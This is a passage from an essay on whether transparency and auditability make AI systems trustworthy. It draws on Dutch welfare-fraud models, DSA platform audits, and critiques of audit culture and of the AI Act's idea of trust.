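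In three of these cases, a supplier or the audited organisation held the missing evidence, so better record-keeping alone would not have helped the auditor. The faults that testing revealed were all in how the systems behaved. A reader of Rotterdam's documents could tell that the model used language skills, but not how much poor Dutch would raise a person's score. Amsterdam's developers had tested their revised model but discovered the new bias only when they used it on real applicants.

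Documents are better evidence of other kinds of fault. An inspector can learn from them, without running OxRec, that its data came from Swedish prisons.

### Whether auditability makes a system trustworthy

European policy on AI relies on an argument that has four premises:

1. People have good reason to trust a system only if others can check the claims about it.
2. Records of how a system was built and how it runs make those claims checkable.
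3. Competent, independent people do check them.
4. When they find faults, somebody corrects them.

A transparent and auditable system therefore deserves trust.

The conclusion goes further than the premises allow. A system can be fully auditable and still fail its audit, as Amsterdam's model in effect did. If all four premises are true, people have good reason to trust the specific claims that have passed a check, and to expect that someone will eventually find and correct other faults. That is valuable, but it is not a reason to trust the system as a whole.

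The cases give good support to the premise about checkable claims. Accenture promised unbiased outcomes in Rotterdam, and a city alderman said on television that there was no bias in the model's input or output. Both claims were wrong, and residents had no way of knowing. But trust can also have a basis other than checks. The algorithm used by the office that decides who is fit to drive was presumably just as good the day before the Court of Audit examined it, and years of sound decisions would have been some reason to rely on it.

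The premise about records is only partly true, because although records helped in every case, the investigators in Rotterdam and Amsterdam also needed to run the model or have someone run it for them. People also disagree about which records transparency requires. *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, by Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues, compared seven laws, standards and guidelines, including the AI Act, and found that they differed considerably on what information to provide and to whom. Two auditors could therefore ask for different files and both believe they had checked a system's transparency.

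The premise that somebody checks has the weakest evidence. Rotterdam had a test for bias and never ran it. The probation service used the wrong formulas for about eight years. Dutch government organisations had not properly assessed half of their AI systems. Several of the DSA's auditors declined to assess the most important obligations. Those who did check thoroughly were often journalists or public auditors who had chosen the case themselves.

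Audit findings often led to action. Rotterdam, Amsterdam and Nissewaard all stopped using their models. But stopping is not always an improvement. The Court of Audit points out that when the Social Insurance Bank switched off an algorithm for assessing personal care budgets, civil servants had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Private companies were more resistant. X rejected its auditor's recommendations, and Pornhub failed on the same point two years in a row.

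Some critics reject the argument's idea of trust altogether. AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that studies automated decisions, published comments on the High-Level Expert Group's draft guidelines in early 2019. Loi, their main author, argues in *'Trustworthy AI' is not an appropriate framework* that trusting someone means relying on them without being able, or needing, to check what they do. On this view, transparency can complement trust but isn't central to it, because people who trust a system will rarely ask for its records and insisting on them shows a lack of trust.

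Trust does usually feel this way, but whether it is justified can still depend on checks. Most airline passengers never read a maintenance log, and they are right to rely on the airline largely because other people check. Job applicants could rely on the ranking tool in the same way if they had reason to believe that someone competent had tested it.

Loi's point is a good reason not to expect audits to make people more trusting. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* reports on a study of attitudes to AI in welfare decisions, which found that even a right of appeal raised trust only slightly and did not change benefit recipients' fundamental rejection of the technology. The recipients' caution is understandable given what happened in Rotterdam.

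In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that audits in general can become rituals. Performance is hard to measure, so auditors examine an organisation's internal controls instead, and the organisation learns to produce whatever the auditors look for. The audit then reassures people without establishing whether the organisation does its job well.

The first DSA audits fit this description closely, since most auditors checked that a procedure for assessing risks existed and largely let the platform define a good assessment. In EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (2026), the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law similarly concludes that the platforms' own risk assessments, in their current form, are unlikely to provide meaningful transparency or accountability. Power's criticism is less convincing for audits that test how a system behaves.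 A well-written procedure could not have satisfied the journalists in Rotterdam, because they had the model and could see what it did. His argument is therefore a strong reason to include tests in audits rather than to give up on auditing.

Like notified bodies, the DSA's auditors are paid by the companies they examine, which gives them a reason to be lenient. X's change of auditor shows that this worry is realistic. But FTI criticised both X and Pornhub while they were paying it, so auditors are not always lenient towards the companies that pay them.

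A company's power to dismiss its auditor may be more harmful than the fee it pays. A regulator could assign auditors, or require a company to keep the same one until it has corrected the faults in the last report. Under either rule, the company would still pay for the audit but would find it harder to escape a critical opinion. The Commission could also require DSA auditors to reach a conclusion on obligations under investigation, which would remove most of the advantage X gained from switching auditors.

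Finally, Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, who study technology regulation at Oxford, object that the AI Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. It treats a system as trustworthy once its risks are low enough. But people's trust also depends on other things, such as their experience of the institution that uses the system, so they may distrust a system that deserves their trust or trust one that doesn't.

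Under Article 9 of the Act, the provider is the first to judge which risks are acceptable. Defenders of the Act can rightly reply that no system is free of risk, so the law has to draw a line somewhere, and that legislators cannot control how people feel, but this does not settle who should decide which risks are acceptable. An auditor can check whether the ranking tool keeps the software company's promise about women, but not whether women should accept a tool that places them up to 10% less often than men. Nobody has asked the women who apply to the supermarket whether they accept it.
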